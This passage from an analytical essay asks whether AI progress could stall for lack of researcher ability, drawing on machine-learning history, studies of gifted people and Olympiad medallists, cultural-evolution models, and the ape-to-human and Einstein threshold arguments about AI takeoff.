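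This is probably the closest case so far to a stall that ended through greater ability. Mathematicians had worked on the hypothesis for 167 years, they needed no new instrument, and software could check the answer. But it isn't obvious whose ability made the difference. Alpöge says he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* describes how Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps that he hasn't yet mastered. Both could also draw on more than a century of number theory that Riemann didn't have.

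Alpöge says his work with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis produced more than 250,000 pages, which would take a person about 34 years to read at 20 pages a day. If the proof has to be that long, a person working alone may not have had enough time to find it, even if each step was easy. Alpöge doubts that it has to be so long. He says the code is "full of garbage", expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary, and thinks the hypothesis "should be easy". If someone finds a short proof that uses familiar ideas, the Riemann hypothesis will look more like Erdős problem 548, which people could have solved but didn't.

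The shortfall claim must also account for the fact that people built the systems that solved these problems. Mathematicians couldn't prove the Riemann hypothesis in 167 years, but engineers still built an AI that could help prove it. Even a real ability threshold in one field may therefore be a temporary obstacle if people can build a more capable solver some other way. The shortfall claim also needs an argument that they can't.

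AI research is also harder to check than mathematics, since nothing like Lean can certify a choice of research direction. In addition, mathematicians had already written down the problems that AI solved. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that finding the right question is often the harder part of research. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering what the key intermediate results should be is often much harder than proving them.

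## Case histories from machine learning

Machine learning has also had long stalls, and people ended several of them. As in other fields, it matters whether those who succeeded had any advantage besides ability, such as faster chips or more data. Five cases cover most of the path from early neural networks to today's systems.

### Training more than one layer

In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an artificial neuron that learns from examples. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. After a wrong answer, a simple rule adjusts the weights. A single perceptron can't learn some easy tasks, such as detecting when exactly one of two switches is on. Two layers of perceptrons can do this, but Rosenblatt's rule needs the correct output for every neuron, and the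 examples give it only for the last layer. He usually wired the first layer at random and trained only the second.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed the limits of single-layer perceptrons in their 1969 book *Perceptrons* and were pessimistic about training deeper networks. Most AI researchers were already working on logic and hand-written rules, and few took up neural networks again until the 1980s.

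Backpropagation solved the problem. It replaces the abrupt threshold with a smooth curve, so that a tiny change in any weight causes a tiny change in the output. The chain rule of calculus then gives each weight's effect on the final error. Suppose raising a weight by 0.01 raises a first-layer neuron's output by 0.002, and each unit of that output adds 3 to the error. Raising the weight adds 0.006 to the error, so the weight should go down. The calculation works backwards from the error through the layers, and finds every weight's effect with little more computation than running the network forwards.

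Backpropagation applies the chain rule, which Leibniz knew in 1676, and control engineers were making similar backward calculations by the early 1960s. According to the survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), Seppo Linnainmaa gave the first efficient general version in a 1970 master's thesis, which did not mention neural networks. Paul Werbos worked out the method at Harvard in the early 1970s, David Rumelhart around 1982, and David Parker and Yann LeCun by 1985. Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), Rumelhart's group learned of Parker's work only after making their own discovery. Werbos suspects that his idea had reached them by word of mouth, but Rumelhart firmly denied this.

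It isn't clear that neural-network researchers had to wait for better computers. Papert later said that the experiments of 1986 were so small that anybody could have run them in the 1960s, but Minsky thought the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive. A computer engineer commenting on an online essay, *the perceptron controversy*, thinks neural-network hardware would have been unaffordable, because a network uses every weight each time it runs. Another commenter replies that training TD-Gammon, a 1992 program that played backgammon nearly as well as the best human players, took about 2 × 10^13 operations, which $10,000 of 1970 hardware could have done in about a day.

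That price is far too low. The CDC 7600, the fastest computer of the time, cost about $5 million and performed roughly 10 million operations a second, so it would have needed more than three weeks. But much smaller demonstrations were affordable, and Shun'ichi Amari published one in 1967 using a network with two trainable layers.

Werbos's experience suggests that researchers mainly lacked belief in the method. He says he showed it to Minsky around 1970, and Minsky told him it wasn't promising. A Harvard scientist told him that a later, simpler version would clearly work but wasn't important enough for a doctorate. Werbos got his degree by applying the method to political forecasting instead. Years later, when an interviewer asked about research funding in the 1960s, Minsky brought up the idea himself. He called it "certainly trivial" and complained that it learned too slowly.

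The essay *backstory of backpropagation* gives bad luck as the most likely reason Rosenblatt's generation didn't find backpropagation, followed by the common belief that real neurons produce only 0s and 1s. Rosenblatt's 1962 book covers neurons with smooth outputs and, in a different chapter, a crude procedure for sending errors backwards. A more able researcher might have combined them. But five people in the next generation managed it, so the step can't have been far beyond what good researchers could do.

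### Convolutional networks

In 1980, the Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima described a network for recognising patterns in images, based loosely on what biologists had learned about vision in cats. Its descendants, convolutional networks, apply the same small detector at every position in an image, so they have far fewer weights to learn. A detector that has learned to find a vertical edge in one corner can find one anywhere. By 1989, LeCun had used backpropagation to train a convolutional network to read handwritten postcodes.

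Most vision researchers took little interest in backpropagation for another two decades. One reason was that support vector machines, a simpler method, did better at recognising handwritten digits, which had been one of backpropagation's best-known successes. Hinton recalls this in an interview quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022).

Opinion changed in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a convolutional network called AlexNet in a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right category for 15.3 per cent of the photographs, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next-best entry. AlexNet had 60 million weights and took five to six days to train on two graphics processors, or GPUs.

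Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) uses the delay as its main example. An idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Ordinary processors carry out complicated instructions in sequence well, but they move all their data to and from memory through one narrow channel. A neural network mostly needs huge numbers of simple multiplications, which a GPU can do in parallel. Companies had developed GPUs for graphics and video games, and researchers began using them for neural networks in the 2000s. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same with two cores and four GPUs.

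Engineers had tried to build special chips for neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s. Hooker says these efforts failed because custom chips cost too much to keep redesigning and had no consumer market. Software was a problem too, since AI researchers mostly used LISP and Prolog, which suited logic but made neural networks awkward to write.

The training data was also new. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million photographs in ImageNet, a collection that Fei-Fei Li's group had assembled by paying people online to label pictures.

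Although the field seems to have had the right idea in 1989, a better idea would have shortened its wait for hardware. Training AlexNet took about 5 × 10^17 operations, which would have taken the Cray-2, the fastest supercomputer of the mid-1980s, about eight years at its top speed. But OpenAI found that by 2019, better methods had reduced the compute needed for AlexNet's accuracy by a factor of 44. A researcher with those methods in 1989 could have done the job on a Cray-2 in about ten weeks, given the photographs. So ordinary researchers could succeed by waiting for hardware, but greater ability might have saved them many years.

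### Recurrent networks and the transformer

A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. Backpropagation trains it by sending an error signal back through every word, and the signal usually shrinks on the way. If it shrinks by 10 per cent at each word, less than 0.003 per cent is left after 100 words, so the network learns almost nothing from the beginning of a long passage. Sepp Hochreiter analysed this problem in a German diploma thesis in 1991. In 1997, he and Jürgen Schmidhuber published a solution, long short-term memory, in which a memory cell carries information forward unchanged. With more data and compute, it became a standard method for speech recognition and translation in the 2010s.

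Translation networks of this kind still had to compress a whole sentence into one list of numbers before translating it. In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention, which lets the network refer back to every word of the original and give more weight to the relevant ones. In 2017, eight researchers, most of them at Google, kept attention but removed recurrence. Their design, the transformer, can process all the words of a training passage at once, which suits GPUs. Their best translation model took three and a half days to train on eight GPUs.

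The GPUs and translated texts were already available, so what researchers lacked was the insight that a network could do without recurrence. But that insight came only three years after Bahdanau's paper, and translation improved throughout that time. Other researchers were also close. Another Google group had used attention without recurrence on a simpler task in 2016, and a month before the transformer paper, researchers at Facebook published a fast translation network that used convolution instead of recurrence.

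If nobody had thought of the transformer, researchers might have reached similar results later by another route. In 2023, Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba, which keeps a running summary of its input much as a recurrent network does, and it matched transformers at sizes of up to a few billion weights.

### The turn to scale

The idea of improving a language program by giving it more data predates 2020. In 2001, Michele Banko and Eric Brill of Microsoft found that simple programs for choosing between easily confused words kept improving as the training text grew to a billion words. In 2017, researchers at Baidu found that the errors of neural networks fell along regular curves as the training data grew.

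In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported such curves for transformers. Each tenfold increase in training compute reduced the model's prediction error by about 11 per cent, and the pattern held as compute increased more than a millionfold. A few months later, OpenAI announced GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Researchers had lacked the money for such a large model and enough confidence to spend it, and the curves helped to provide the confidence.

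Able researchers also made an expensive mistake about how large models should be. Kaplan's group recommended using most of any extra compute to make models larger. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that the amount of training text should grow just as fast as the model. Their 70-billion-weight model, Chinchilla, beat an earlier 280-billion-weight model trained with the same compute. Several companies had therefore spent two years training models that were too large for their data. Researchers of similar ability corrected the mistake by running more careful experiments.

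### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In OpenAI's tests, o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems on a hard American mathematics exam at the first attempt, while its predecessor GPT-4o solved 12 per cent. OpenAI disclosed little about the method, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar one in January 2025. In DeepSeek's method, the model makes many attempts at each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the reasoning in successful attempts more likely. With this training alone, a DeepSeek model improved from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent on the same exam.

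Ronald Williams, who had worked on the 1986 backpropagation paper, published a basic rule for learning from rewards in 1992. By 2022, researchers had shown that language models solve more problems when they write out the steps, and that training them on their own correct solutions improves them.

They still needed a good enough model to start from. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, a batch of 1,000 attempts will almost never include a success, and the model has nothing to learn from. If it solves the problem once in ten attempts, each batch contains about 100 successes. The method's returns therefore rise steeply once the model reaches a certain level of ability. Researchers could reach that level by training larger models, without becoming more capable themselves.

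DeepSeek also tried more elaborate approaches, including a search over possible steps similar to the one AlphaGo used to beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, but reported that they didn't work well enough. It published its method only four months after OpenAI released the o1 preview, though it already knew that something of the kind was possible.

### Whether these steps needed rare ability

In most of these cases, the researchers who succeeded had more compute, more data or more confidence than those before them. Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) finds the same pattern over 70 years of AI research. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers tried to build their own understanding of the problem into their systems. This helped for a while, but then progress levelled off, and a general method that used far more computation eventually did much better. In a speech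 recognition contest in the 1970s, for example, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

Sutton's explanation is that researchers plan as though their compute will stay the same, which would make adding human knowledge one of the few ways to improve. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, far more compute becomes available. If he is right, the history supports the view that search can take the place of understanding, which is the reply to the shortfall claim.

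But somebody had to invent the general methods. A bigger computer would not have helped Rosenblatt train his first layer. Sutton also describes very able people making the same mistake for decades, and better judgement might have saved them much of that time.

Independent rediscovery is more direct evidence that a step didn't need rare ability. If an average of five people would find an idea independently over some period, the chance that nobody finds it is less than 1 per cent. If the average is one, the chance is about 37 per cent. Backpropagation had at least five apparent discoverers, so it seems unlikely that it would have gone undiscovered. But an idea with only one discoverer wasn't necessarily harder to find, because people stop reinventing an idea once it is famous. The transformer became famous almost immediately, while backpropagation remained obscure for sixteen years.

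If hardware decides which ideas succeed, as Hooker argues, researchers may wrongly regard some good ideas as failures. Her example is capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to fix weaknesses in how convolutional networks handle rotated objects. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs. A new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two or three years to develop, so companies design chips for methods that already sell. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) similarly warns that chips built for transformers could put alternatives such as text diffusion at a disadvantage. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for hardware that isn't yet widely available, which would also give manufacturers a reason to build it. Hooker admits that it is hard to know how any idea would have done on different hardware.

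Hardware doesn't explain every delay. By 2015, researchers had enough compute to train very deep networks, but adding layers made the results worse. In one experiment, a 56-layer network made more errors than a 20-layer one, even on the pictures it had trained on. Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft solved this by letting each layer add a correction to its input instead of replacing it, and won that year's ImageNet contest with a 152-layer network. The idea took insight, but another group had published a related solution a few months earlier. According to *backstory of backpropagation*, Rosenblatt had drawn connections of this kind in 1962.

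Cyc is a better example of skilled work that failed to overcome an obstacle. In 1984, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began writing down common-sense knowledge as logical statements that a computer could reason with. By his death in 2023, the project had taken about 2,000 person-years and produced tens of millions of statements. It found some commercial uses but never came close to general common sense. Perhaps the approach could never have worked, or perhaps a far more intelligent team would have found a better way to organise the knowledge. AI researchers didn't have to find out which, because language models learned a good deal of common sense from ordinary text. Progress would stall in the way the shortfall claim predicts only if every practical route were too hard, and Cyc is evidence about just one of them.

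### A record of successes only

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, say in *But aren’t there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?* that it isn't clear any important obstacles remain. If some do, they think the field will probably overcome them, as it overcame earlier ones with AlexNet, AlphaGo and GPT-3.

The history of machine learning can't show that every step is within human researchers' ability, because histories of the field mostly list the steps people managed to take. If there were twenty steps and people were capable of only fifteen, the list would show fifteen successes, just as it would if people were capable of all twenty but hadn't got to the last five. Someone who saw researchers overcome five obstacles out of five might reasonably put the chance of overcoming the next one at six in seven, but only if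 an insurmountable obstacle would have appeared on the list as a failure.

It may still show whether progress has been approaching a limit. If researchers were getting close to one, each new step might take longer, and fewer people might be capable of it.

| Step | Main idea available | Clear success | Wait in years | Mainly missing | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training several layers | 1970 | 1986 | 16 | Belief, and a link between fields | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams |
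| Convolutional networks | 1989 | 2012 | 23 | Compute and labelled pictures | Chip makers, Li's group, Krizhevsky and colleagues |
| Transformer | 2014 | 2017 | 3 | The insight that recurrence was unnecessary | Researchers mostly at Google |
| Scale | 2017 | 2020 | 3 | Money and confidence | OpenAI and its investors |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 2022 | 2024 | 2 | A good enough starting model | OpenAI, then DeepSeek |

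The waits have become much shorter, but this depends heavily on the choice of starting dates. The transformer took 20 years if we count from long short-term memory in 1997, and reinforcement learning for reasoning took 32 if we count from Williams's rule in 1992. The table also leaves out ideas that have not yet succeeded, such as one from 2015 that will succeed in 2040, so recent waits are bound to look short.

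The field has also grown. Yudkowsky and Soares note that major AI conferences in 2025 were nine to ten times as large as in 2012. If the number of researchers grew as much, three years of work at the 2025 rate equals nearly thirty years at the 2012 rate. Each step may therefore have needed as much work as before, or more, even though the waits were shorter.

It's also hard to tell whether progress has come to depend on fewer people. The 1986 backpropagation paper and the AlexNet paper had three authors each, but the transformer paper had eight, the GPT-3 paper 31, and DeepSeek's about 200. Large teams could still depend on a few members for the crucial ideas. Some names recur, such as Hinton's on the backpropagation and AlexNet papers and Sutskever's on the AlexNet and GPT-3 papers. Few people may have their ability, but few people worked on neural networks before 2012, so the same names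 were likely to recur anyway, and early success brought them better students and more money. DeepSeek caught up quickly, which suggests that at least two separate groups could make the most recent advance.

### The dispute over a missing idea

Starting from problems that researchers identified long ago, and checking which remain, avoids counting only successes. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network to add one to small numbers, then trained it to add two, and it lost the ability to add one. Researchers have reduced this forgetting in many ways, but most AI models still stop learning when their training ends. Researchers have also known since 2013 that a network can misidentify a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. In 2024, the best published defence still failed on about a quarter of the pictures in a standard test.

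People handle both problems well, so solutions are possible in principle. But neither problem is a clear example of an ability threshold. Defences against altered pictures have improved gradually, and companies have partly avoided the forgetting problem by giving models notes and longer texts to work from. AI has also become far more capable without either problem being solved.

Some prominent researchers think a missing idea of this kind now limits progress. LeCun has argued for years that predicting text can't teach a system enough about the physical world. Predicting video one pixel at a time doesn't work well either, because the details of what happens next are too uncertain. He wants systems that predict only an abstract description of what comes next, for example that a cup will fall, but not the path of every drop that spills. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to develop this approach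 at a new company. Sutton said in September 2025 that language models were a dead end because they don't learn from their own experience as they work. Two months later, Sutskever said that scaling up alone was no longer enough and that models generalise much worse than people.

Predictions of this sort have a mixed record. In 2022, LeCun said that no model trained only on text would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models were answering such questions correctly by the following year. In July 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares gave Pokémon video games as an example of AI's weakness at long-term memory and planning, although Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had finished one in May with the help of extra software. The mathematical results of 2026 make it harder to argue that systems built on language models can't reason, but they don't resolve Sutton's complaint about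 learning from experience or show that such systems understand the physical world as well as people do.

None of these critics claims that people can't find the missing idea. LeCun believes he already knows roughly what it is, and Sutskever has founded a company to look for it. They could be right that an idea is missing even if AI development doesn't need more intelligence than researchers have.

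If progress stalled, forecasters could learn little from the first few years, since vision researchers took 23 years to make convolutional networks a clear success. But with ten times as many researchers as in 2012, five years without progress would involve more work than any of the waits in the table, and would be much better evidence of a serious obstacle, provided compute and data had kept growing.

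## Comparisons of ability among people and between species

Each step in the history of machine learning happened only once, so nobody can say how it would have gone with less able researchers. Psychologists and economists can instead measure ability in thousands of young people and track what they later achieve. But few of these studies show whether more able people make discoveries that others never could, or only make the same discoveries sooner, and that difference matters for the shortfall claim.

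### The threshold hypothesis

The threshold hypothesis in psychology holds that intelligence helps people to be creative up to an IQ of about 120, which about one person in eleven exceeds, and that intelligence beyond that adds little or nothing. If this were true of research, many researchers would already have all the intelligence that helps with it, and it would be hard to argue that AI development needs more than researchers have.

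People usually credit the threshold hypothesis to the psychologist J. P. Guilford, but *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* (Weiss, Steger and colleagues, 2020) points out that he instead thought high intelligence was almost necessary for creativity but didn't guarantee it. When he checked his own data for a level at which the relationship changed, he found only a gradual rise. The 2020 paper looked for such a change in two samples, of 456 and 438 people, using three statistical methods, and found none.

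Many earlier studies split their samples at an IQ of 120 and found a weaker correlation between intelligence and creativity above it. But a correlation shrinks when everyone in a group has similar scores, even if each extra point matters as much as before. If the correlation were 0.5 in the whole population, with no threshold, it would be only about 0.23 among people above 120. This may explain why *Threshold Theory Tested in an Organizational Setting*, which compared correlations among 4,257 leaders, found support for the threshold hypothesis.

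*Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential* (Chiang, Siu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by fitting a line that could bend at any IQ score. The 9,358 Hong Kong students in the study had to think of as many uses as possible for something like a newspaper or a pen. The line bent at about 102, not at 120. Above 102, the number of ideas still rose with IQ, but more slowly. A further 30 points went with less than one extra idea, when the average student had nearly twelve.

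But listing uses for a newspaper isn't much like doing research. Weiss and colleagues describe a study that found thresholds on several tests of this kind but none for what people had created in their lives. *A conditional threshold hypothesis for creative achievement* argues that the effect of intelligence on achievement depends on other traits, such as openness to new experience.

### Differences within the top one per cent

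The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth began in 1971 and follows more than 5,000 people, according to *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*. Most of them took the SAT, an American university entrance test, at about age 12. A test designed for their age group would not have distinguished between them, because they would all have got nearly everything right. Lubinski and Benbow (2021) say in *Intellectual Precocity* that over a third of the range of human ability lies within the top 1 per cent.

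Researchers divided more than 2,300 participants from the top 1 per cent into quarters by score and compared their achievements more than 25 years later. The top quarter had done much better than the bottom quarter. Riot IQ's *Is very high intelligence more beneficial than moderately high intelligence*, a page by a company that sells an IQ test, gives the ratios as about 3 for holding a patent, 3.6 for earning a doctorate, and 4.6 to 5 for publishing literary or scholarly work. Education doesn't explain all of this. Among 1,586 participants, *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* found that higher scorers were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication even when their highest degrees were at the same level.

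The study also followed 320 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning. Of these, 44 per cent earned doctorates, 15 per cent held patents and 7.5 per cent had tenure at a research-intensive university. In the general population, fewer than 2 per cent earn a doctorate and about 1 per cent hold a patent. For a similar group of 259 people at Duke University, the corresponding figures were 37, 9 and 4.3 per cent.

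Tenure rates don't rise very steeply with ability. *Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (2014) covers 1,650 people in the top 1 per cent for mathematics, of whom 4.1 per cent had tenure at a major research university. In groups that were a hundred times more selective, the rate ranged from slightly higher to nearly twice as high. This comparison probably understates the effect of ability, because the less selective group was about a decade older when tenure was counted.

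The participants may also have differed in their parents, schools and ambitions. The writer Erik Hoel, quoted in a reader's comment on Stewart-Williams's *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, objects that 95 per cent of the top 1 in 10,000 group had some form of accelerated education, so researchers weren't observing the effects of talent alone. This is a good reason to distrust comparisons with the general population, and perhaps with the rest of the top 1 per cent, but a weaker reason to distrust comparisons within a group where nearly everyone had the same advantage.

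The bigger problem for the shortfall claim is that Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005) counted patents and tenure, and neither shows whether abler people can make discoveries that others can't. Universities have a limited number of permanent posts, so people who are only slightly abler can win most of them. A patent count doesn't show how hard the inventions were. Both measures are reasonably good for the study's own purpose, which was to test whether the threshold hypothesis holds for creativity.

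Reasoning tests without a time limit come closer to measuring reach. Raven's matrices, the pattern puzzles that Chiang and colleagues used to measure intelligence, were originally untimed, and people's scores still varied widely. Some people evidently don't solve the hardest puzzles even when they can take as long as they like. But test-takers don't have the decades, colleagues and libraries that researchers have.

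### Olympiad scores and later mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives some of the world's best school-age mathematicians six problems a year, worth seven points each. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced the careers of all 4,710 people whose last Olympiad was between 1981 and 2000. After adjusting for country and year, they found that each extra point was associated with 2.6 per cent more publications and 4.3 per cent more citations. Ten extra points, slightly less than the typical spread of scores, would be associated with about 30 per cent more publications and 50 per cent more citations. Points on the hardest problems were the best predictor of later success.

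The differences were much greater for the highest honours. Gold medallists with a doctorate in mathematics were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as people with mathematics doctorates from the top ten departments. But only about 0.2 per cent of the participants won one, or roughly nine people, so a few careers had a large effect on this figure. The pattern extends beyond mathematics. Science Olympiads produce only about 1,000 medallists a year, yet Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang found that medallists go on to win 10 per cent of the world's most prestigious science prizes.

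A gradual relationship between ability and achievement can produce a figure like the fiftyfold one, so the figure doesn't show that the value of ability rises steeply near the top. Suppose that the quality of people's best work follows a bell curve in two groups, and that one group's average is half a standard deviation higher. If a prize requires work one standard deviation above the lower group's average, members of the abler group are about twice as likely to win it. If it requires work four standard deviations above that average, they are about seven times as likely. The ratio grows even though no level of ability in the example has a special effect. Speed also matters, because the Fields Medal goes only to mathematicians under 40, which excludes anyone who would have proved the same theorem at 55.

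Olympiad scores also reflect training and enthusiasm, and a high score could itself help a career by raising confidence or helping someone get into a better university. Agarwal and Gaule say they can't test directly whether scores have this effect. They did find that circumstances matter a great deal. Participants from low-income countries produced 34 per cent fewer publications and received 56 per cent fewer citations than participants from rich countries with the same score. The gap in publications is about as large as the one associated with a 13-point difference in score.

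### When a leading scientist dies

If a field depends on the rare ability of its leaders, the unexpected death of one should slow it down. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang tested part of this in *Superstar Extinction* (2010) by studying 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly or early. Their co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 per cent and didn't recover.

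*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, covers 452 such deaths. Collaborators published less in the dead scientist's area afterwards, but people who had never worked with the scientist published about 8 per cent more. Many of them were newcomers who drew on different earlier research, and their extra papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. While alive, the stars seem to have discouraged outsiders from entering their fields.

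The stars weren't irreplaceable, but their replacements may have been just as able. The stars came from a pool of about 13,000 elite life scientists, far more than the handful of people who might rival Einstein. A field that can lose one star might still stall if it lost all of them. Much of the life sciences also depends on experiments, and the result could be different in a more theoretical subject.

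None of these samples goes beyond the human range. Achievement keeps rising with ability up to about the top 1 in 10,000, but nobody can tell from these samples whether it would keep rising, level off or rise faster above the most able people.

### Knowledge that builds up

Comparisons between species cover a far wider range of ability, but species differ in more than individual intelligence. Chimpanzees crack nuts with stones and learn the technique from each other, yet it hardly improves over generations. Human techniques do improve, and several models suggest that this depends on how well each generation copies the last.

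In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich imagines that everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled member of the old one. A typical copy falls short by an amount α. Copies also vary, through luck and experiment, by an amount that depends on β, and occasionally one is better than the original. If there are N learners, the best of them differs from the person they copied by an average of

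β(ln N + 0.577) − α

Skill builds up over the generations if the population is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577) and declines if it is smaller. If α is seven times β, the threshold is about 616 people. If better teaching lowers α to five times β, it falls to about 83. A group just above the threshold could eventually develop very complicated tools, while one just below it would lose most of its tools, even if their members were equally intelligent.

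Henrich's example was Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Its few thousand people later stopped making bone tools and some other things their ancestors had made. Archaeologists dispute Henrich's explanation, partly because the Tasmanians may have stopped needing some of these tools, and partly because population size poorly predicts how many kinds of tools other peoples had.

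Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland focused on how accurately techniques are copied in *Transmission Fidelity Is the Key to the Build-Up of Cumulative Culture* (2012). In their simulation, groups could invent new techniques, improve old ones or combine two into a third, and they forgot techniques they copied badly. Small improvements in copying were enough to start a long build-up of knowledge. The rate of completely new inventions made little difference, because groups that copied badly lost inventions about as fast as they made them.

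These are thresholds in the transmission of knowledge. Below them, even a brilliant individual's discovery is lost when that individual dies, so the group's progress is a poor guide to what any of its members could achieve. Individual intelligence still matters if cleverer animals copy more accurately, but the relevant ability may be narrower than general intelligence. In a 2007 experiment, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half and 106 chimpanzees. The two groups did about equally well on problems involving space, quantities and causes. On problems that involved learning from others or understanding them, the children got about 74 per cent right and the chimpanzees about a third.

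An AI company can copy a trained model perfectly, so AI systems don't have quite the same problem that Henrich described. But they can still lose what they learn while working. If one copy spends a week finding out why an experiment failed and leaves no usable record, the other copies will have to find out for themselves.

### The step from apes to humans

In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the difference between apes and humans is evidence of a threshold in intelligence itself. A human brain is three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's but has the same main parts, with no extra part for engineering. Our ancestors' brains grew bit by bit, yet people have gone to the Moon and chimpanzees are not close to doing so. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI could cross a similar threshold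 after an equally undramatic change. They say this might take a model three or four times as large, or a new design and ten more years of research, and that nobody knows enough about intelligence to say which.

They also allow that crossing the threshold may have required several abilities at once. If AI systems are ahead of early humans in most of these but behind in one, such as long-term memory, fixing that weakness could produce a sudden jump. Their broader case doesn't depend on such a jump, because they expect superintelligent AI to be just as dangerous if it arrives gradually.

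Size alone is unlikely to be the trigger. The same page mentions an unofficial estimate that GPT-4 has about a thousand times as many weights as GPT-2, which came out four years earlier. If that's right, AI models have already grown by a far larger factor than the difference in size between chimpanzee and human brains. They became much more capable, but no single increase had an effect like the arrival of humans. The comparison is loose, since a weight in a neural network isn't equivalent to any particular amount of brain tissue.

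The timing of human history also poses a problem for the argument. Human brains were about their present size roughly 300,000 years ago, but people started farming only about 12,000 years ago. Most of the technological gap between people and chimpanzees therefore opened up long after brains had stopped growing, as people accumulated knowledge. A person raised without language or tools would also be far from able to reach the Moon.

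Still, chimpanzees have never made a bow and arrow, and it's hard to believe that a million more of them would. This is a very clear example of an ability threshold, whether they lack the ability to invent or to learn from others. It makes a second threshold above human ability more plausible, but it doesn't show that one exists.

In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to the argument from apes. Evolution didn't select chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or building up culture, because these skills brought their ancestors little benefit. It would not be surprising if a few simple changes made chimpanzees much better at them. Our ancestors evolved such changes quickly when their circumstances changed and the skills became more useful. People are also better than chimpanzees at the tasks chimpanzees evolved to do, but by much less. AI companies,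 in contrast, want their systems to be useful at every stage. They would find the simple changes early, so no large, neglected improvement should remain for later.

That seems right for abilities companies can measure, such as writing code that passes a test. But judgement about research directions is hard to test, so companies may be training it barely more directly than evolution selected chimpanzees for engineering. If someone finds a good way to train this judgement, there could be a jump that Christiano's argument wouldn't predict.

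His account also implies that if evolution began to favour technology only recently, it has had little time to improve the ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* (2014) that people may be close to the least intelligent species that could start a technological civilisation, since our ancestors presumably started one soon after they became able to. This counts against the idea that human intelligence is near some natural limit. It also gives some support to the shortfall claim, because a species that can only just do science has no particular reason to expect that it can do all of it.

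### A steep rise at Einstein's level

The forum post *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* puts the steep rise much higher, around the level of the greatest scientists. In 1905, while working full time in a patent office, Albert Einstein explained the random motion of small particles, argued that light comes in separate packets, introduced special relativity and derived E = mc². His brain can't have been very different from those of other leading physicists, and he hadn't had several times as much training. Small changes at this level may therefore have enormous effects on what someone can discover, even without AI improving itself.

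The post compares someone 6.4 standard deviations above average with someone at 5.4. If ability follows a bell curve, they would be about one in 13 billion and one in 30 million people, respectively. But nobody has measured ability that far above average, and there is no strong reason to think the bell curve still holds there.

One commenter objects that in science the credit goes to whoever makes a discovery first. A runner who wins every race by a metre collects all the gold medals, though she is barely faster than the runner-up. Special relativity fits this description fairly well, since Henri Poincaré had much of the mathematics by 1905. General relativity fits it less well, because although David Hilbert arrived at similar equations in November 1915, he was building on Einstein's idea of gravity as the curvature of space and time. Without Einstein, physicists might have waited decades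 for it.

Another commenter argues, much as Christiano does, that evolution had little reason to make people good at abstract physics, so a lucky combination of genes could produce a large improvement. The commenter adds that AI developers already train their systems on abstract reasoning and have probably found most of the easy adjustments. Others suggest that Einstein's advantage was creativity or a willingness to pursue unfashionable ideas, or that he lived when easier breakthroughs were available.

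Einstein spent most of his last thirty years looking for a theory that would unite gravity with electromagnetism, and failed. Physicists of the time knew little about the forces inside the atomic nucleus, so he may have lacked facts that insight could not replace. His exceptional ability, which had helped him greatly on other problems, was almost no help on this one.

### Making researchers more intelligent

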